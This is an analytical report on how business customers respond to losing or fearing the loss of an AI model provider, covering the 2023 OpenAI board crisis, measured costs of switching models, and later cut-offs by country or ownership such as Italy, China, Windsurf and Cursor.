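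Customers who want only reliability can buy the same closed model from a second host, which is safer than switching to a less controlled one. Amazon and Google both sell access to Claude, for example. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure problems were the main cause of the failures it examined at Microsoft, and a second host can help with those. A second host doesn't help when the developer or a government withdraws the model, because every host then loses it at once.

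## November 2023: what OpenAI's customers did during the board crisis

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By the following Tuesday, about 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees were threatening to quit unless he came back (Wahba, 2023, *What OpenAI customers should do amid potential staff mutiny*). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered Altman a job and was ready to hire OpenAI's staff too. On November 22, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return.

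The service kept running throughout the crisis, but customers had reason to fear that the people who maintained the models would be gone within days. That was a much larger threat to the service than OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. If leadership turmoil alone can drive customers away, it should have done so in November 2023.

### What an inquiry shows

The Information reported on the Monday that more than 100 OpenAI customers had contacted Anthropic over the weekend. Others had approached Google Cloud and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses. Many were also considering Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which offers OpenAI's own models. The figure for Anthropic is the best known from that week, and several other outlets repeated it, but it came from one unnamed person. Anyone who could count Anthropic's inquiries was probably close to the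 company, and so had some reason to make the number sound impressive.

Even if the figure is right, a hundred customers is small compared with the roughly two million developers OpenAI had said earlier that month were using its models, although the hundred may have included some very large accounts. There is also no baseline, because nobody published how many OpenAI customers wrote to Anthropic on an ordinary weekend.

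A customer who sent an inquiry was worried, or at least curious, but may not have tested another model, signed a contract or moved any work. For example, The Economic Times' *OpenAI spat highlights perils of leaning on a single GenAI tool* reports that Krish Ramineni, chief executive of Fireflies, which makes an AI notetaker for meetings, called four or five vendors and partners over the weekend. In those same days, Fireflies was negotiating a very big contract with OpenAI and working with OpenAI's staff to deploy more of its technology.

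The sellers probably started some of the conversations. Amazon set up a team to answer questions from OpenAI's customers and drew up a list of targets. Google's sales staff offered to match OpenAI's prices and added cloud credits, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Desmond's *ChatGPT Competitors See Opportunity in Management Churn*. Customers who accepted may have moved for the discount, though the crisis prompted Google to offer it.

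Cohere's president, Martin Kon, reported a "significant increase" in inquiries but gave no number, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Shakeup Has Companies Seeking Alternatives*. Cohere benefited from this story because it was also telling its investors that businesses now wanted a stable provider. It reported strong interest again in 2026, after trouble at another rival, Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees "huge" inbound after the US blocks Anthropic's latest models*. Both statements may well be true, but neither shows how many customers Cohere won.

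OpenAI had the opposite interest. When Altman formally returned, he told staff in a message OpenAI published that the company "did not lose a single customer." He probably meant large business accounts, since a service with that many users loses some every day. But he wrote less than two weeks after his dismissal, too early for most companies to have tested a replacement or reached the end of a contract. A company that moved half its requests to Claude would also still have counted as a customer.

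The closest thing to a count is a survey of 81 OpenAI users that Vellum, which sells software for switching between models, ran from November 20 to 26. Kirkovska (2023), in *User Confidence in OpenAI vs. Alternative models/providers*, reports that 53.1% had "significantly reduced confidence" in OpenAI. But only 3.7% (three people) said they were switching that day. Another 21% said they were very likely to switch, 24.7% said somewhat likely, and 32.1% were unsure. Vellum's contacts were probably more interested in switching than most customers, so even 3.7% may be too high for OpenAI's customers as a whole.

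The same survey suggests why so few acted. When asked for the three things that mattered most in staying or leaving, 63% of respondents chose reliability and uptime, and 25.9% chose company leadership. OpenAI's leadership had collapsed without a similar collapse in uptime. The most common obstacle to leaving, chosen by 45.7%, was judging whether another model was good enough.

### The destinations customers named

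Six customers told reporters where they might go. They were Fireflies, the investment bank Morgan Stanley, the software firms EvaBot and DSQ Solutions, the Indian chatbot company Haptik and the map company MapmyIndia. The table orders the options they named from most to least controlled.

| Destination | Customers who named it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models through Azure | Morgan Stanley, Fireflies, DSQ Solutions, Haptik (as a fallback) |
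| A rival's closed model | Morgan Stanley, Fireflies, EvaBot, DSQ Solutions |
| An open-weight model | Fireflies, EvaBot, MapmyIndia |
| The customer's own model | Fireflies |

Moving to Azure changed a customer's seller more than its model. In 2023 Microsoft accepted only customers who had applied for access, and it ran its own filters, so a customer who moved there lost little or no protection. Morgan Stanley had begun this move before the crisis. Based on McKay's *OpenAI Customers Exploring Alternatives Amid Company Crisis*, the dismissal seems to have sped it up, but the bank would have ended up on Azure anyway, so its move adds little to the displacement caused by the crisis.

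The rival closed models were mainly Anthropic's, with some interest in Cohere's and Google's Bard. Among open-weight models, customers mentioned Meta's Llama 2 most. Fireflies and EvaBot both listed it alongside closed models. MapmyIndia's chief executive, Rohan Verma, named only open-weight alternatives, Llama and Mistral, but presented them as options his company already looked at, and partly as a matter of national self-reliance.

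Vellum's survey gives more support to the idea that instability leads to less controlled models. When it asked which alternatives users were considering, 60% chose open-source models, 47.3% Anthropic's and 41.8% OpenAI's through Azure. The percentages fit a total of 55 people, so about a third of the sample apparently skipped the question. Kirkovska thinks the attractions of open models were security, flexible hosting and lower cost, which would have appealed to the same people a month earlier. Without an earlier survey, nobody can tell how much of the 60% came from the crisis. (Only 3.6%, or two people, chose Cohere, in the very week that Cohere was reporting its rush of inquiries.)

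Customers also had a practical reason to prefer Azure to Llama 2, which was well behind GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Haptik's chief executive, Aakrit Vaish, told The Economic Times that in the worst case customers could easily move from OpenAI to Azure. If OpenAI's staff had left for Microsoft, many customers would probably have followed them and kept using the same closed models.

Large companies seem to have thought similarly. During the crisis, the research firm ETR collected comments from technology managers in finance and insurance and at a large nonprofit, and SiliconANGLE's *The OpenAI meltdown* (2023) printed some of them. One manager wanted to hedge across several companies, one was working with Microsoft, and one thought it might be easiest to avoid both OpenAI and Microsoft until things settled. None of the printed comments mentioned open models.

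### Whether firms diversified

By early January the talk of an exodus had faded. Dotan (2024), in *OpenAI Turmoil Pushes Customers to Diversify*, found that companies were looking for additional suppliers rather than dropping OpenAI outright. Most of his examples are firms that already had some protection. Walmart reminded some of its developers to use an internal platform that can swap one model for another. The networking company Aviatrix confirmed that its tools did not depend on OpenAI alone and kept using ChatGPT. Blueshift, which sells marketing software, told anxious clients that it could already switch them to models from Amazon.

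Firms did diversify over the following months. For *16 Changes to the Way Enterprises Are Building and Buying Generative AI*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Wang and Xu (2024) interviewed dozens of leaders at large companies and surveyed 70 more. About six months earlier, most of these companies had been experimenting with one model, usually OpenAI's, or two at most. By March 2024, all of those interviewed were testing several, and most were designing their software so that switching models required little more than changing one connection.

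That timing fits the crisis, but it also fits other explanations. The leaders wanted to match models to tasks, avoid dependence on one supplier and get new models quickly. Avoiding dependence is the reason most likely to reflect the crisis, but Wang and Xu attribute it to companies' experience with cloud providers and the speed of the market, and never mention Altman's dismissal. Some users had been considering alternatives well before the dismissal. Cyprus Mail (2023) reported that startups were already worried in April 2023 about relying on OpenAI because Microsoft might compete with them.

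Anthropic also released Claude 2.1 on November 21, while Altman was still out of his job. The model could take in up to 200,000 tokens at once, and several of the leaders who spoke to Wang and Xu called that capacity a key reason for adopting Anthropic. Every customer was exposed to both the crisis and the new model, so a chart of Anthropic's customers that winter would show their effects as a single rise.

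The crisis probably led some firms to connect a second model sooner. Firms that stopped using OpenAI because of it are much harder to find.

### Why OpenAI later lost business share

OpenAI did lose a lot of market share among businesses over the next two years. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates each provider's share from surveys of a few hundred buyers. The figures below come from NBC Miami's *Business spending on AI surged 500% this year to $13.8 billion* (2024) and Menlo Ventures' *2025* (2025).

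| Provider | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 34% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 24% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 12% | 21% |
| Meta | 16% | 16% | Part of the remaining 12% |
| Cohere | 3% | 3% | Part of the remaining 12% |

The timing of the first drop fits poorly with a delayed effect of the crisis. In April 2024, five months after Altman's return, Fortune (2024) still described OpenAI as the big winner with corporate customers. Menlo attributes the drop to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. It was better than GPT-4 at many tasks, especially programming.

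Cohere's share stayed at 3%, even though the company sold itself on stability and reported a spike in inquiries. If fear of instability had driven the shift, Cohere's share should have grown. Anthropic and Google, which both released much stronger models, roughly doubled their shares. The market was growing fast, so Cohere still gained business, but no faster than the market as a whole.

Buyers' own explanations don't settle whether the crisis led them to switch. In Menlo's 2024 report, as quoted by Willison (2024), firms said they changed models for security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%). Only "security and safety" might reflect the crisis, if it includes doubts about a provider's management, but companies more often use the phrase to mean protecting their data.

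Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its numbers should be checked against a second source. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in OpenAI, predictably gave OpenAI a larger share. In January 2026 it put that share at about 56% of the surveyed companies' spending on models, roughly twice Menlo's figure for 2025. Both firms still found Anthropic gaining at OpenAI's expense. Technology chiefs in the a16z survey attributed this to rapid improvements in Anthropic's models since the second half of 2024, according to The Decoder.

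The sharpest change came later still. According to Ramp data in Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026), OpenAI received 60% of first-time business buyers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic in early December 2025, but by March 2026 Anthropic was receiving over 73% of all first-time buyers' spending. These firms had not been paying for AI in 2023, and a boardroom dispute more than two years old is unlikely to explain a shift that happened within a few months.

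An indirect effect is harder to rule out. A firm that connected Claude as a standby in December 2023 could easily move work to it when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, so the crisis may have helped Anthropic later. None of the surveys covered when or why firms first connected a second provider. They do show that by 2025 worry about suppliers was not the main motive for using several vendors. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, found that companies did so mainly because different models were good at different things. Companies had also become more willing to buy directly from OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas a year earlier many had preferred to go through a cloud provider.

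The move to open-weight models that many firms had planned did not happen in these years. In early 2024, 46% of the leaders Wang and Xu surveyed preferred open models, and some companies aimed to split their use evenly between open and closed ones. Menlo found that the open share of enterprise use fell from 19% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, partly because Meta's Llama had fallen behind. By early 2026, more than a third of the companies in a16z's survey preferred closed models, and that preference was growing. One of their reasons was data security, which had been a leading argument for open models two years earlier.

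## What it costs to change models, as measured in 2025 and 2026

A developer can point a program at a different model by changing one name in the code, but switching usually takes more work than that. The new model may respond differently to the same instructions, and someone has to find the differences. The amount of work limits how many customers switch because of a shock at their provider. It also affects where they go, because some models take more work to switch to than others.

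### What a customer has to redo

The first task is usually revising the prompts, the standing instructions that a company sends with each request. Staff often spend months adjusting them to one model. For example, a car insurer may have added "do not guess the date of the accident" because its first model kept guessing. When it changes models, the insurer may be able to drop that line but have to add three others.

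The company then has to re-test the outputs. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), from a company with more than a dozen products built on language models, explains that a candidate model might do badly with the old prompt but well with a new one, so a fair comparison of five models needs five sets of prompts. But the testers can now compare outputs against the old model's answers, which they couldn't do when they first built the product. After a sudden withdrawal, they can do this only if someone saved those answers.

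Agents are harder to move to a new model because they use tools, such as a database search or a payment system. Providers use somewhat different formats for describing and calling tools. Translating between formats is mechanical, but a new model may also call the right tool at the wrong moment, which only testing will reveal.

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on the customer's own examples. The customer can't transfer that training to another model, because it changed the parameters of the original one. The customer keeps the examples but has to train the new model on them.

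*When the Model Retires* (2026) measured some of this work in open-source applications, using file-level data on 3,931 migrations that followed a model's retirement. It sorts the applications by what their code does. Retrieval applications, for example, look up documents and pass them to the model.

| Type of application | Share of applications | Median files changed | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
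| Prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Agents and tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned | 2% | 14 | 693 |

In a smaller sample checked by hand, prompt-only applications again needed about seven lines, while the three heavier types needed between 224 and 411. The exact figures for the heavier types are therefore uncertain, but these types clearly needed far more lines than prompt-only applications. Their developers were no more likely to move early, so they had more work left when the retirement came.

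Counting lines of code leaves out the hours people spent reading the models' answers. Only 16% of the migrations touched a test file, which could mean that most developers did little formal testing or that their existing tests still worked. Open-source projects also rarely have a purchasing department, so these migrations would rarely include purchasing work.

Large companies have to approve a new model before using it, and the paperwork can take longer than changing the code. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies need documented data handling, audits and a supplier they can hold liable. Downloaded model weights come with none of these. A company that hosts the model can supply some of them, but it also has to pass the security review. These requirements therefore favor a rival's closed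 model that the customer has already approved, and most disadvantage an open-weight model run on the customer's own servers.

The cost of changing staff habits is the hardest to estimate. Programmers learn how much to trust an agent, and they build up permissions, shortcuts and links to other software around it. Taboga lists such setups among the switching costs that protect the large American providers, but doesn't estimate how large those costs are.

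### What routing software removes

Routing software, such as OpenRouter's, gives customers access to many models through one connection. This removes most of the work of connecting a new supplier and some of the work of translating between tool formats. OpenRouter charges a 5.5% fee on the credits customers buy (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, 2025).

A router can't check whether the second model's answers are good enough. It also doesn't retrain a fine-tuned model, change anyone's habits or reliably rewrite the company's prompts. It can add to the security review, because another company now handles the data.

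Few of the open-source applications had a layer of this kind. *When the Model Retires* found that developers mostly added one afterwards, and that 94% of migrations meant editing source code because the model's name was written directly into the program.

### The price of moving a conversation

Researchers have a precise price for only one part of the switching cost, stored context. A model normally keeps no memory between requests, so a customer's program resends the whole conversation at every turn. The model computes many intermediate numbers for each token it reads. Through caching, the provider can keep these numbers and reuse them when the next request begins with exactly the same text.

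A customer who moves to another model has to pay for it to process everything again, because the numbers saved in a cache work only with the model that produced them. Caching saves a lot of computing. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model on a laptop's graphics card. A request with about 65,000 tokens of text took 48.1 seconds from scratch and 0.21 seconds with the text cached. Providers pass some of the saving on as a discount. On one DeepSeek price list, cached text costs 2% of the normal rate.

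To measure the cost of switching models, the researchers sent identical conversations to a DeepSeek model that had them cached and to a Qwen model that did not. They repeated this twenty times at each of three lengths, and put a unique marker in every sentence so that Qwen could not have any of the text cached. Switching to Qwen cost 1,225% more than staying with DeepSeek for conversations of 10,000 tokens, and 2,529% more for those of 200,000, but Qwen was still 44% to 47% cheaper than DeepSeek would have been without its cache.

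Both figures are correct because each compares the same Qwen bill with a different DeepSeek bill. In the table, the cached DeepSeek bill equals 1, and the other two bills follow from the published percentages.

| Request | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, cached | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen, not cached | 13 | 25 | 26 |
| DeepSeek, not cached | 25 | 45 | 47 |

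The large premium is therefore the discount that a customer loses by leaving. Qwen also splits the same text into about 1.4 times as many tokens, which raises the bill for using Qwen. The premium grows with the length of the conversation because no cache can cover the new question and answer in each request, and these make up a smaller part of the bill for a long conversation.

Switching models mid-conversation costs very little money. At Qwen's list price, sending a 200,000-token conversation to a new provider costs about three US cents, compared with roughly a tenth of a cent for staying with a provider that has cached it. At Kimi K3's input price, which Taboga gives as $3 per million tokens, the same conversation would cost about 60 cents. The customer pays this once per conversation, because the new provider can then cache it too. They would pay it repeatedly only if their setup kept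 sending the conversation to models that hadn't cached it.

The premium may not matter after a provider shock, because if the old model is gone, the customer can no longer get its cached price. The wait for an answer may be more noticeable. With 200,000 tokens, Qwen took 70.6 seconds to begin its answer without a cache, while DeepSeek took 1.5 seconds with one. Most of that gap came from Qwen being slow, since it still took 41.4 seconds with the text cached.

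Lu and colleagues tested only two low-cost services, and they compared prices without measuring how well the second model continued the work. Their results also don't cover chat apps that store a user's history and preferences on the provider's servers. Users of those apps have to get a conversation out of the app before they can send it to another model, a step that developers who already hold the full text don't need.

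### How quickly customers adopted new models

New models spread quickly on OpenRouter, which suggests that switching costs there were not very high. Fradkin tracked daily use on the platform from January to April 2025, a period in which Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Use of each model jumped immediately and levelled off within a few weeks, although Gemini 2.5 Pro kept growing at a slower rate.

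Like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two Gemini models did not visibly draw users from rival companies. Gemini 2.0 Flash was soon used more than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, but use of those models did not decline as it grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no obvious effect on the others either, though customers could then get only a free version with tight limits. The fuller study by Demirer and colleagues, which replaced Fradkin's, found that use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model flattened as use of Gemini 2.5 Pro grew. This is weak evidence of switching, because they saw no sudden change in use when Gemini 2.5 Pro launched.

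The market was growing so fast that a new model could succeed by attracting only new work. Quick adoption is therefore weak evidence of what happens after a shock, when customers have to move existing work.

Fradkin also found that customers stuck with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when a cheaper model beat it on a programming benchmark. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% without its extended reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Claude was still the most used model in both coding apps he examined, Cline and Roo Code, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. Programmers may have valued something the benchmark didn't measure, or they may have been used to Claude.

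Fradkin saw a mix of models in each app, but that mix can arise even if each user sticks to one model. Records for individual firms are better evidence of whether customers use several. Using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still put over 90% of their use on a single model, so they seem to have been trying out the others rather than relying on them.

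Even this probably overstates how many firms had a second supplier. Nearly all widely used models on Azure in that period came from OpenAI, so a firm with two models usually got both from the same developer. The data also can't show whether a firm bought Claude elsewhere.

### Why customers paid more for closed models

Nagle and Yue (2025) report in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens from May to September 2025 and brought in about 96% of the revenue. On a test of graduate-level science, open models averaged about 90% of the closed models' scores.

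The size of the price gap depends on which average is used. Over the whole period, weighted by use, open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones, so closed models are about 6.4 times as expensive. For the summer of 2025, the study gives averages of $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, a ratio of about 8. Taboga's numbers don't match because he puts the whole-period ratio, "around six times", next to the two summer prices. Open models cost 87% less than closed ones, but Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, writes that closed models cost 87% more, which is a much smaller gap.

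Some customers were paying more for a model that scored worse. Qwen 235B, an open-weight model, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a science test and a programming test at about a tenth of the price, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue simulated moving all such work to an open model that was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. In the simulation, average prices fell by about 70%. Scaled up to the whole market, the saving would be $24.8 billion a year.

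Switching costs are only one of ten possible explanations Nagle and Yue list for why customers didn't save that money. Others include qualities that benchmarks miss, the wish for a supplier to hold liable, and not having noticed the better model. Nagle and Yue can't separate these explanations, so the sum can't be read as the cost of switching. On OpenRouter the technical connection takes almost no work to change, so customers there must have stayed mostly because of testing, trust, habit or preference. Customers could also have saved some of the money by moving to newer closed models, so part of the reason they didn't save it is that they were slow to leave any old model.

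Price and usage data from OpenRouter also suggest that customers move between hosts of the same model much more readily than between models. By Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate, when one host of an open-weight model cut its price by 10%, that host's use rose by about 11%. Across different models, *State of AI* found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. The comparison is rough because OpenRouter's software picks cheap hosts by default, and the figure across models doesn't adjust for the fact that better models tend to cost more.

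In 2026, open-weight models handled most of OpenRouter's tokens, so whatever kept customers with their existing models in 2025 had weakened. Even so, Taboga estimates that closed models from the four largest American developers handled nearly three times as much text there in July 2026 as in January. Lindy, a startup, reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Evidently, a large enough saving can pay for a lot of re-testing, even when no shock at the provider prompts the move.

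### When a standby pays

A company can pay part of the switching cost in advance by testing a second model and keeping it ready. This is worthwhile when

p × d × l > c

where p is the yearly chance of losing the main model, d is the number of days the company would lose before a replacement worked, l is the net loss per day, and c is the yearly cost of the standby.

Suppose a company has a 25% chance of losing its model in a given year, and would lose $5,000 a day for the ten days it needs to replace it. The expected loss is 0.25 × 10 × $5,000 = $12,500 a year, so a standby that costs $8,000 a year is worth having.

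If the provider's older model stays available and can do 70% of the work, the net daily loss falls to $1,500 and the expected loss to $3,750. The standby then costs more than it is expected to save. This is the main reason the withdrawal of a single model should lead fewer customers to switch than the loss of a whole provider would.

A customer that loses its entire account can't fall back on the older model, so the two risks have to be calculated separately. If the 25% consists of a 20% chance of losing only the best model and a 5% chance of losing everything, the expected loss is $3,000 plus $2,500, or $5,500, which is still less than the $8,000 cost of the standby. A company ten times the size, with the same standby cost, would have an expected loss of $55,000 and should buy the standby. Large websites were likewise the most likely to add a second provider after the attack on Dyn.

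Advance notice lowers d. When OpenAI decided to stop supplying the coding company Cursor in 2026, it gave about two and a half months' warning (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). A customer who can finish testing in that time may lose no days. Having a simple application also lowers d. If switching takes six lines of code, the company can switch quickly after a disruption, so it has less need of a standby, even though one would take little work to set up.

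The formula assumes that the standby works when the main model fails. This assumption favors an open-weight model on the company's own servers over a rival's closed model. The company has no similar reason to consider the lost safeguards, because misuse would mostly harm other people.

### Lock-in and the European rules

Switching costs also affect how a provider treats the customers who stay. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a provider that sells access to its model and also has its own app competing with its customers' apps. It can give those customers slower or more limited service without raising its price. In the model, this pays when

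α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > f × r × η ÷ q

The left side is the business the provider's own app gains. It depends on how much the model matters to an app's quality (α), the profit margin on the provider's app (m), that app's market share (S) and each rival's share (s). The right side is the access revenue the provider loses. It depends on the access fee (f), the chance that a rival buys access (r), the quality of service that rival gets (q) and how readily rivals leave when service worsens (η).

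With invented values of α = 0.5, m = 2, S = 0.4 and s = 0.1, the left side is 0.28. If f = 0.5 and both r and q are 0.8, the right side is half of η. If rivals can barely leave (η = 0.3), the right side is 0.15, so the provider benefits from worse service. If they can leave easily (η = 1), the right side is 0.5, and the provider would lose more from worse service than it gains.

Besanson assumes lock-in without measuring it, and he notes that routing software weakens it. If he is right, a customer with a tested alternative is less likely to get poor service, so even customers who never expect to switch have a reason to set up more than one vendor.

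The EU's Data Act is meant to make it easier for customers to switch providers. Its switching rules have applied since September 2025 to "data processing services", meaning on-demand access to a shared and scalable pool of computing resources. Providers can require at most two months' notice and normally have 30 days to complete the transfer. From January 12, 2027, they may not charge for the switch.

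The rules do not name AI models as a category. A closed model sold through a cloud connection seems to fit the definition, though this is not settled. Even if the rules apply, they deal mainly with contracts, fees and data. A customer could take its prompts, outputs and training examples. It could not demand the provider's model parameters, because the act excludes material protected by intellectual property or trade secrets. This exclusion probably covers a fine-tuned version of a closed model too. Rewriting prompts and re-testing would cost as much as before. The rules also protect customers who choose to leave a provider, as Constantin points out, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

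## 2024 to 2026: customers cut off by country or by owner

In November 2023, OpenAI's customers feared losing access, but the service kept running. From 2024 to 2026, other customers did lose access to a model, or received notice that they would, because of their country or owner. Since they didn't choose to leave, price and quality can't explain why they lost the model, but both can explain what they chose next.

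### Italy, spring 2023

The first of these cut-offs lasted about four weeks. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once, without warning its users, and reopened it on April 28 after adding privacy information, an opt-out form and an age check.

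Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly GitHub activity of more than 8,000 developers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Italians also searched Google more for tools that get around blocks, and their use of the anonymity network Tor clearly rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that developers lost time looking for a way back to ChatGPT and soon found one.

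That is plausible, but they could not see whether the developers whose output dipped were using the tools. Their follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 GitHub users and finds instead that less experienced Italians produced more and better code in the short term, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The 50% drop is therefore a poor guide to how much developers depended on ChatGPT. The evidence on circumvention is stronger because it doesn't rely on the coding data.

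Someone who reaches ChatGPT by hiding their location is still subject to its filters and monitoring, although OpenAI no longer knows which country they are in. OpenAI also left its API open to Italian developers, and within days one of them launched PizzaGPT, a website that passed visitors' questions to an OpenAI model. OpenAI could still filter those requests, but it could not tell the visitors apart or ban them individually.

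Few Italians seem to have switched to another company's model, and the research on GitHub Copilot found no large shift there either. They had few alternatives, because Google had not yet opened its chatbot Bard to Italy and most people could not get Claude. They also had little reason to look further during a four-week ban that OpenAI was visibly trying to end.

### OpenAI's block on China, July 2024

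China was never on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but many Chinese developers reached its API through servers abroad. In late June 2024 OpenAI emailed them that it would block such traffic from July 9. It said only that it was taking extra steps against use from unsupported regions, and did not explain the timing.

Chinese AI companies responded within a day or so. Zhipu offered 150 million free tokens and help with migration. Baidu offered new customers 50 million, plus more to match their OpenAI usage. Alibaba's cloud division also offered free tokens and migration help. Most of the models in these offers were closed. The companies ran them on their own servers, under Chinese rules that require providers to filter content and register models that serve the public. Developers who accepted moved from OpenAI's safeguards to a set with more emphasis on political speech.

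There is little evidence of how many customers accepted. None of the companies published a count of customers who had come from OpenAI. Baidu reported that its Ernie models handled more than 600 million requests a day in August 2024, up from about 200 million in April. The block came between those dates, but so did a price war in May, when Baidu made two of its models free. The figures also include requests from Baidu's own products.

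Many Chinese products would have used domestic models anyway. Since August 2023, companies had needed a registered model to offer generative AI to the Chinese public, and OpenAI's models were not registered. The block therefore mattered most to firms that used GPT internally or sold products abroad. Some of those firms could still use OpenAI's models, because Microsoft continued to offer them to eligible Chinese businesses through Azure data centers outside China.

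### Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership, September 2025

Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, but firms there could buy it through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore. On September 5, 2025, Anthropic barred, with immediate effect, any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions where it does not sell Claude, no matter where the organization operated. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such firms to share data or help intelligence agencies. It also feared distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one.

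An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's sales were then running at about $5 billion a year, so the expected loss was a few percent of sales.

Zhipu again made an offer the same day, with free tokens and a coding subscription that it advertised at a seventh of Claude's price. This time the model was the open-weight GLM-4.5. Customers could run it inside Anthropic's Claude Code program by changing a few settings, so they could keep their tools and habits. The subscription sold well enough that Zhipu had to limit new sales in January 2026. But it cost only a few dollars a month and attracted buyers in many countries, most of whom had never been barred from Claude.

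One barred customer was Trae, a coding tool owned by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In November 2025 it withdrew Claude from its international version but kept Chinese models and closed models from OpenAI and Google, which still served Chinese-owned products outside China. So even a firm excluded for its Chinese ownership did not have to turn to open-weight models.

Others kept using Claude without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The labs were gathering training data, not using Claude as ordinary customers, but the accounts show that a determined buyer could still get access.

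### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf makes a code editor in which programmers can choose among models from several companies. In spring 2025 the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy it. Soon afterwards, Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, with less than a week's notice, according to Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025).

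The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* (2025) reports two reasons that Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan gave for the cut. He said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and that Anthropic was short of computing power. The shortage may well have been real, but Anthropic still had to decide which customers' access to cut, and it chose Windsurf, which its rival OpenAI was about to own.

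Windsurf did not say what share of its work went to Claude. It had some Claude capacity from other hosts, but not enough for existing demand, so it removed direct access to Claude for free users and told them they could use their own Anthropic accounts. For everyone else, it added capacity from those hosts, which was possible because Anthropic had restricted only what it sold to Windsurf. It also cut the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. All of these options were closed models, and most were still Claude.

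OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, and another coding company, Cognition, agreed to buy Windsurf on July 14. Two days later Windsurf announced that all paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic could hardly have solved a computing shortage in two days, so the change of buyer was probably the reason.

### Cursor, August to December 2026

Cursor, a larger code editor, had a similar dispute with OpenAI. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owns Grok developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced it would end its supply contract with Cursor on November 12.

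OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* attributes the decision to the new owner's record. It accuses Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company, and cites Musk's testimony that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, but said it would not supply any future models during the notice period, including its forthcoming Astra.

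OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of anything. According to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the owner mattered so much because Cursor's customers generate a large stream of OpenAI's answers to real programming problems, which would be valuable training data for Grok. IDC also notes that the withdrawal would have helped OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, by weakening a competitor.

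Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of its user traffic. Truell had an incentive to make the loss sound small, and many developers on X did not believe the figure. An accurate figure could still understate Cursor's dependence on OpenAI, if programmers saved its models for their hardest problems. If the figure is right, the loss could have moved at most about 5% of Cursor's traffic to open-weight models.

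Cursor could still offer several other closed models. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that within hours Anthropic said it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor. According to Constantin, Cursor also sold Google's Gemini models, and since July every plan had included Grok 4.5, which Cursor developed with SpaceX's AI division. IDC expected Cursor to depend more on Anthropic and saw "meaningful adoption" of the newer Grok 4.6, but gave no figures. It was writing six days after OpenAI's notice, so most of that adoption must have come before the notice.

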